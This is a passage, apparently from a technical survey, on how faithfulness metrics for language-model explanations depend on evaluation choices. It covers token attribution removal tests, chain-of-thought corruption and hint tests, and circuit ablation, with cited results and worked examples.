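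Wickstrøm and colleagues propose averaging each method's rank over all acceptable settings, so that nobody gains by picking a favourable one. They acknowledge that these averages also depend on which methods are compared. In the original example, B has an average rank of 1.50 and A has 1.67. If the researcher drops C, both average 1.50, although neither has changed. With or without C, A and B each beat the other three times. In Wickstrøm and colleagues' own results, the top two of three methods average 0.29 and 0.31 on a scale where 0 is best, a small difference given their standard deviations of 0.14 and 0.31.

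Win counts leave out margins, so the researcher should look at both. If C's one win over A were by 0.001, with an interval that included zero, the researcher could fairly report that A was never clearly worse than C. If C won by 0.20, it would be worth investigating what about the sixth condition suits C.

A flawed metric can also produce a stable ordering. Picard and colleagues compared deletion, which replaces the most important pixels first, with insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image and restores the most important pixels first. Rankings by insertion changed much less with the choice of replacement values. But 80 percent of the insertion score came from very unfamiliar images, so the metric gave higher scores to methods that quickly brought the image back to something the model could recognise. Sufficiency may have a similar weakness on text, since it keeps only a few words.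 Diagnosticity and planted shortcuts can help show whether a stable metric is also sound.

### How failures appear in the results

| Pattern in the results | Possible reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every method scores about the same as random | The model barely responds to the removals, or the methods miss the important words | Report no ranking, and find out which reason applies |
| The order changes with the replacement rule | The rules measure the effects of different changes to the text | Report each rule separately, and claim only the orderings they share |
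| The order changes with the dataset | The methods suit different texts, tasks or trained models | Limit each claim to its dataset, and repeat the test on new data |
| One method wins only when the metric replaces words as it does | The metric rewards the shared procedure | Use a rule that none of the methods uses |

When every method scores close to random, a direct search for the best-scoring explanation can show why. If even that explanation scores only slightly above random, the range of possible scores is too narrow to rank the methods well, and the researcher needs another metric, cut-off or dataset. If it scores far higher, the metric works and the attribution methods are missing important words.

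Basu and Chakraborty used deletion to test 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method. In 18 of them, the explanation beat fewer than half of the random token sets. Nine of those 18 win rates are within five points of 50 percent, and one of the intervals they report for other combinations extends more than five points on each side. Many of the 18 may therefore be no different from random, and ranking them would mean little.

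In one comparison, Llama 3.2 was tested on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and the order of the explanation methods changed with the replacement rule. With deletion, attention had a win rate of 86.4 percent and gradient had 83.7 percent. With filler words, attention fell to 42.6 percent while gradient stayed at 83.4 percent. Averaging the two rules would put gradient ahead and hide that attention led under deletion. The results support the claim that gradient did well under both rules and attention did well only under deletion.

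More data will not always resolve such a conflict, because two rules can give different rankings even for a linear model. Suppose one feature has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. Setting each feature to zero separately changes the output by 0.3 and 0.9 respectively, so the second looks more important. Adding random noise that averages 0.5 to each changes the output by 1.5 and 0.5 on average, so the first looks more important. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, setting features to zero favours methods such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, while adding noise favours plain gradients.

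If the ordering changes with the dataset, testing one trained model on both kinds of text, as Chrysostomou and Aletras did, can show whether the text or the training data caused the change.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) deliberately produced the last pattern, using a BERT classifier and sentences from film reviews. Word omission scores a word by deleting it. Marg replaces the word with alternatives that BERT considers likely. HEDGE scores a group of words by replacing the rest of the sentence with padding. The table gives AOPC (higher is better) under three kinds of alteration.

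| Method | Top words deleted | Top words replaced using BERT | Low-ranked words padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word omission | 0.541 | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | 0.391 | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | 0.978 |

Each method wins the test that alters the text in the same way the method does. Ju and colleagues conclude that removal metrics only measure how similar one attribution method is to another, and that researchers should not use them for comparisons. This conclusion is broader than their results support. HEDGE came last in both tests that altered the top-ranked words, so its last place does not depend on the choice between those two rules. The test in the third column also changes which words the researchers alter, so HEDGE's win there may not be due to padding alone. A test that padded the top-ranked words would help to separate the effect of padding from the effect of altering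 different words.

The same concern applies to a recent benchmark by Saifullah and colleagues, which found that occlusion was the most faithful of 13 methods overall. Occlusion replaces parts of a document and records the change in the output. The benchmark's framework defines replacement values for both the methods and the metrics, so occlusion may have ranked first partly because it shares a procedure with the metrics. Repeating the test with replacement values that occlusion had not used would show how much of its lead remains.

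### Judging a published comparison

Good figures on how often papers vary these settings are hard to find. Wickstrøm and colleagues say that using a single type of replacement is common, but they cite three examples and give no count. Getting a count would require going through papers individually, as *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) does for the general evaluation practices of 312 papers that introduce explanation methods. Even systematic evaluations can leave out basic statistics. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) answers "N/A" to a checklist question about error bars and instead reports the standard deviation between metrics. That shows how much the metrics disagree, but not whether the difference between two methods would hold on other texts.

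Existing checklists help with some of this. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes ten items to report, including the exact output explained, the unit that receives a score, the reference input, the random seeds and the known failure modes. But it asks for only one faithfulness metric, and a paper could meet all ten requirements with a single replacement rule. Basu and Chakraborty recommend at least two rules and a comparison with random token sets. Combining these proposals with the procedure above gives a short list of questions for readers:

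- Does the metric test the claim that the paper makes about its explanations?
- Do the results cover at least two replacement rules with different side effects, and more than one cut-off?
- Does the winning method work in the same way as the metric, or did the researchers tune it on that metric?
- How far above random importance scores is each method?
- Are there intervals for the paired differences between methods, with a correction for the number of comparisons?
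- In how many conditions does each pair of methods keep its order?
- If the paper compares models, does it put their scores on a common scale, as normalised AOPC does?
- How closely do the datasets, models and prompts match the reader's own?

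## The same checks for chains of thought and circuits

Language models can also explain an answer by writing out their reasoning before they give it, which is called a chain of thought. Researchers who study a model's internals offer another kind of explanation, a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out a task. Neither assigns scores to input tokens, but researchers also test both by damaging the written reasoning or the components and checking whether the model's output changes. The results again depend on how they do the damage.

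### How a written chain is scored

Four common tests, which Tamera Lanham and co-authors introduced in 2023, corrupt the chain and ask the model to answer again.

| Test | What happens to the chain | Result that counts as faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Only the first part remains | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Dots replace the text | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Another model replaces a word with its opposite | The answer changes |
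| Paraphrasing | Another model rewords the text | The answer stays the same |

A binary version records only whether the answer changes, while a continuous version measures how far the model's confidence in its original answer falls, much as comprehensiveness does.

Hint tests alter the prompt instead. A researcher might add to a question that a professor favours option B. If the model switches to B and its chain of thought never mentions the professor, the test counts the chain as unfaithful.

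Corrupted chains can be as unfamiliar to a model as damaged sentences. In an example from *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), the prompt falsely states that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays hurling, then asks whether he plays baseball. With the chain "Satchel Paige professionally plays the sport hurling, not baseball", the model's confidence in "no" is 0.96. Early answering cuts the chain to "Satchel Paige profess", and confidence falls to 0.05, which gives a nearly perfect faithfulness score of 0.91. But the prompt still contains the statement about hurling, so the model still has the information it needs. The broken-off sentence probably caused much of the drop.

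### Explanation pairs made by editing the model

To find out which metrics work, Zaman and Srivastava extend diagnosticity, which measures how often a metric scores the more faithful of two explanations higher. Random text would make a poor unfaithful explanation, so they edit facts in the model instead. In one edited model, Rihanna is a researcher, and in another she is a lawyer. Both models should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is therefore faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second.

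In the main experiments, an edit is simply a new fact placed in the prompt, and the researchers write the explanations to match. There are four tasks:

- Fact-checking uses yes-or-no questions like the one about Rihanna.
- Analogy asks the model to complete pairs such as "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to". One model can rely on Paris being the capital of France, while the other has been told that the capital is Lyon and can rely only on Paris being a French city.
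- Object counting asks how many items in a list are, for example, fruit. The edits change which items count as fruit but not how many.
- Multi-hop reasoning uses 200 questions that combine several facts.

The table gives diagnosticity for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Ties count as half, so a random metric would score 0.5. CC-SHAP compares the input tokens that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for the explanation.

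| Metric | Fact-checking: Qwen | Gemma | Object counting: Qwen | Gemma | Multi-hop: Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 | 0.893 | 0.630 | 0.843 | 0.682 | 0.585 |
| Early answering | 0.756 | 0.838 | 0.566 | 0.724 | 0.468 | 0.435 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 | 0.427 | 0.614 | 0.579 | 0.542 | 0.402 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 | 0.442 | 0.488 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 | 0.525 | 0.425 | 0.385 | 0.448 | 0.525 |

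The filler-token test ranks first in every column. It beats the other four metrics in 29 of 32 pairwise comparisons, including those on the analogy task. Early answering is second with 18 wins.

The table omits the analogy task because the edits there often failed. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the faithful explanation was less surprising to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies, perhaps because the models had learned the real capitals too well. The researchers call the analogy results unreliable.

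The design of the pairs also helps the filler-token test. The two explanations in a pair have similar lengths, so replacing either one with dots leaves almost the same text and should leave the model about equally confident. The test then mostly gives the higher score to whichever explanation made the model more confident before the corruption. In one variant, a single short run of filler replaces the whole explanation. This makes the two corrupted prompts identical, so as long as the model gives the same answer with both explanations, only the original confidence can affect which one scores higher. This variant did better than the standard test on every task except object counting, where it did about the same.

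A researcher could therefore get much the same ranking without corrupting anything by checking which explanation raises the model's confidence more. A model that has just read that Rihanna is a researcher may well be more confident after an explanation that agrees. This weakens the evidence that the filler-token test can detect when a model relies on a chain of thought it wrote itself.

### When the filler-token test loses its lead

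Zaman and Srivastava repeated the comparison with larger models, edits to the model's weights, and explanations the model wrote. The next table shows how the best and worst metrics from the main experiment did on two tasks with versions of Qwen2.5.

| Setting | Filler tokens: fact-checking | Filler tokens: counting | Paraphrasing: fact-checking | Paraphrasing: counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, 7B | 0.828 | 0.630 | 0.556 | 0.425 |
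| Instruction-tuned, 7B | 0.578 | 0.663 | 0.488 | 0.386 |
| Instruction-tuned, 32B | 0.692 | 0.942 | 0.292 | 0.117 |
| Instruction-tuned, 72B | 0.538 | 0.903 | 0.758 | 0.137 |
| Edited weights, 7B | 0.498 | 0.496 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| Model's own explanations, 7B | 0.485 | 0.528 | 0.596 | 0.534 |

On object counting, the filler-token test does even better with the larger models. On fact-checking, its score falls from 0.828 with the original 7B model to 0.578 with the instruction-tuned version, and paraphrasing overtakes it at 72B.

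The test does no better than guessing on either task when the researchers edit the weights. Failed edits may explain this for fact-checking, where far fewer edits passed the check than before, but are a less likely explanation for object counting, where more passed.

On the model's own explanations, paraphrasing performs best overall, and the filler-token test is close to chance on all four tasks. These explanations often fail to mention the edited fact, so the one labeled faithful in a pair may not be more faithful than the other. Researchers who want to test real chains of thought therefore have to work with doubtful labels, because the pairs with the most reliable labels are artificial.

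The conclusion also changed between versions of the paper. In an earlier version, Zaman and Srivastava called paraphrasing the most reliable metric, and the filler-token test scored 0.280 for Gemma on fact-checking, compared with 0.893 in the published version. One possible cause is how the metric treats a rise in confidence. In a published example, replacing a chain of thought with dots raises the model's confidence from 0.85 to 0.95. The signed change gives the explanation a negative score, but an unsigned change would give it a positive one. In the published version, Zaman and Srivastava note that the choice between signed and unsigned changes has a large effect on the results, but they do not say whether it explains the reversal.

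### What a paraphrase should show

A paraphrasing score as low as 0.117 means that the metric ranked the unfaithful explanation higher in almost nine pairs out of ten, far more often than guessing would. Reversing the metric's direction would give a score of 0.883.

The paraphrase test assumes that rewording a chain of thought without changing its meaning should not affect the model's answer. If the answer does change, the model may be relying on something hidden in the wording. But the test works only if the paraphrase preserves the meaning.

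Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, using four models that answered the same multiple-choice questions in eight languages. They had another model paraphrase the first three quarters of each chain and let the original model finish it. On a text-similarity scale where 1 means identical, the median paraphrase scored between 0.68 and 0.82, depending on the language, while the median chain with an added mistake scored at least 0.99. The paraphrases changed the answer in 16 percent of cases, twice as often as the mistakes did. Resck and colleagues therefore treat paraphrasing as another kind of damage, and interpret a larger drop in confidence as a sign that the chain is more faithful.

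The same drop after a paraphrase thus counts against a chain in one study and in its favour in the other. Neither reading fits every result. For the 72B model, reversing the direction would raise the score on object counting but lower the score on fact-checking from 0.758 to 0.242.

The strength of a corruption can also vary within one test. The model that added the mistakes was told to make a single substitution, but did so in only 49 to 67 percent of cases. In Swahili, the most heavily altered tenth of chains had a similarity of 0.26 or less to the originals, because the model had rewritten or cut them. A language's chains could therefore seem more faithful only because they were altered more. Resck and colleagues repeated their analysis with controls for similarity and with only single-word edits, and report that their main finding largely held. If other studies published the amount of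 change alongside their scores, readers could check them for this problem.

### Continuous and binary scores

Zaman and Srivastava compared the binary and continuous versions of the four corruption tests on Qwen2.5-7B. The continuous version had higher diagnosticity in 12 of 16 combinations of test and task. The largest gain was for the filler-token test on fact-checking, where diagnosticity rose from 0.500 to 0.828. Three of the four exceptions involved the paraphrasing test.

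The binary scores stay close to 0.5 because ties are frequent, as with the single-token flip metric. The earlier version of the paper counted ties as failures, which gave the binary filler-token test a diagnosticity of 0.008 on fact-checking and inflated the gain from continuous scoring to 0.816. Counting ties as half reduces the gain to 0.328, which is still large.

Once a researcher has chosen continuous scoring, the exact formula matters less for ranking individual chains. Resck and colleagues scored each chain by the drop in the answer's probability, by the drop in its logarithm, and by whether the answer changed. The table gives Spearman correlations between the scores.

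| Test | Probability and log-probability | Probability and answer change |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Filler tokens | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Adding mistakes | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Paraphrasing | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The near-perfect agreement in the first column comes mostly from how the two continuous scores are calculated. The models were almost certain of their original answers, with an average probability of 0.99 in English and 0.93 in Yoruba. If the original probability is near 1 for every chain, both scores depend almost entirely on the probability after the corruption, and a lower probability raises both. A researcher can therefore use either formula to rank chains, but one score does not independently confirm the other's ranking.

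Two formulas can rank chains identically and still lead to different conclusions about averages. The study tested whether models depend more on their reasoning in languages with less training text, and whether this effect is stronger for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions. In the paraphrasing test, each tenfold increase in a language's training text reduced the average drop in probability by 0.015 for knowledge questions and 0.013 for reasoning questions, but it reduced the average drop in log-probability by 0.22 for knowledge questions and only 0.03 for reasoning questions. Logarithms give much more weight to the few answers whose probability collapses, so they can change an average without changing the order of the chains. The effect was stronger for knowledge questions in 11 of the 12 combinations of four tests and three formulas, and significantly so in seven.

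Agreement between models was much lower. For each pair of models, Resck and colleagues correlated the two models' average scores across languages and subjects. The correlations ranged from 0.10 to 0.52 with log-probability and from 0.30 to 0.63 with probability. They are not directly comparable with the correlations in the table, which compare individual chains rather than averages. All the correlations between models are positive, but where they are lowest, one model's scores would poorly predict which languages and subjects are hardest for the other to answer without its reasoning.

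### Comparing a chain's steps with random steps

A large drop in confidence after text is removed may show only that any deletion disrupts the model. Basu and Chakraborty therefore applied their win rate, the share of random selections that an explanation beats, to whole reasoning steps instead of tokens. They compared it with ERASER-style scores in 120 settings (ten models, six reasoning tasks and two metrics). The passing thresholds were 0.5 for the ERASER-style score and 55 percent for the win rate.

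The two tests disagreed in 53 settings, or 44 percent. In 49 of these, the ERASER-style score passed and the win rate failed. The paper describes the 44 percent as disagreement on comprehensiveness, but its examples include sufficiency, so the figure seems to cover both metrics.

For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of commonsense questions, comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19 percent. Removing the selected steps had a large effect, but removing random steps usually had a larger one. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that high raw scores often reflect damage to the input rather than the quality of the explanation.

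The 44 percent figure depends on where the two pass marks are set. One model passed the win-rate test on grade-school arithmetic with 56 percent, and two others failed the ERASER-style test on medical questions with scores of 0.48. A low win rate also does not show that the model ignored its reasoning, because the win rate tests whether the model needs the removed steps more than other steps, while the raw score tests whether it needs them. In a five-step calculation where every step is necessary, removing any step ruins the answer, so no selection of steps can score much higher than the others.

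Which unit a researcher removes can also change how models rank. In a preliminary test on 50 arithmetic problems, Basu and Chakraborty measured how often removing the selected units did more damage than removing random ones.

| Model | Removing tokens | Removing steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.13 | 0.80 |

DeepSeek-R1-7B ranks last when the unit is a token and a close second when the unit is a step. The individual values are rough because they come from 50 problems, but a change from 0.13 to 0.80 is too large for sampling error alone to explain.

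### Hint tests and the judge

A hint test shows whether a chain of thought leaves out one known influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a later paper by Zaman and Srivastava, argues that an explanation that fails this test is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A short text cannot report everything that affected the answer, and a chain might omit the hint while still describing reasoning that the model used. On multi-hop questions, many of the chains that failed the hint test counted as faithful under other metrics, including more than half of them for some models.

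This shows that the tests measure different things, but it does not show that the chains that failed are faithful. A lenient metric would pass most chains, including most of those that omit a hint the model used, and several of the corruption tests did little better than guessing on the edited models. Testing whether a model will disclose an improper influence still requires something like a hint test, because a chain can be essential to the answer and still omit that influence.

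Hint tests also need a judge, either a person or a program, to decide whether a chain acknowledges the hint. Suppose a hint changes 100 answers from each of two models. Model A mentions the hint plainly in 40 chains and alludes to it in 5 more. Model B mentions it plainly in 30 and alludes to it in another 30. A judge that counts only plain mentions puts A ahead, by 40 percent to 30, while one that also counts allusions puts B ahead on the same chains, by 60 percent to 45. A study can guard against this by reporting the rates under both rules and checking a sample of the judgments by hand.

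### Switching off the rest of a model

To test a circuit, a researcher switches off the components outside it and measures how much of the model's behaviour remains. This resembles sufficiency, with model components in place of tokens. A common example is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The researcher subtracts the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary", and reports the share of this difference that remains when only the circuit is active.

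To switch off a component, the researcher has to replace its output with something, just as when removing a token. The replacement can be zero, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink and "John" is correct.

In an invented example, four attention heads (components that move information between tokens) together give "Mary" a lead of 4.5. Heads 1 and 2 contribute 1.5 each. Head 3 adds 1.0 for "Mary" whichever name is correct. Head 4 adds 0.5 for the correct name, so its output averages zero over prompts split evenly between the two names. Circuit X consists of heads 1, 2 and 3, and circuit Y of heads 1, 2 and 4.

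| Output of the head outside the circuit | Lead kept by X | Lead kept by Y |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 89% | 78% |
| Set to its average | 89% | 100% |
| Copied from the prompt with the other answer | 78% | 100% |

X scores higher when the missing head outputs zero, and Y scores higher under the other two rules. Setting outputs to zero requires the circuit to account for the model's constant preference for "Mary". The other rules supply that preference from outside the circuit, so the circuit has to account only for how the model tells the two names apart. Someone studying that ability would have reason to prefer Y, but the zero rule would lead them to choose X.

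The researcher also chooses between switching off whole components and cutting the connections between them. A circuit often specifies which head passes information to which. If the researcher switches off only whole heads, the remaining heads can still pass information through connections that the circuit leaves out. Cutting those connections too makes the test stricter, and a circuit that passed the weaker test may fail it.

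Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that the scores of published circuits are highly sensitive to how researchers switch off the rest of the model, including details that look insignificant. They conclude that a score reflects these choices as well as the circuit, because the task the circuit has to perform partly depends on them.

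A higher score is not always better. If a head outside the circuit works against the correct answer, switching it off can raise the circuit's lead above the full model's. The circuit then scores over 100 percent, even though it leaves out part of what the model does.
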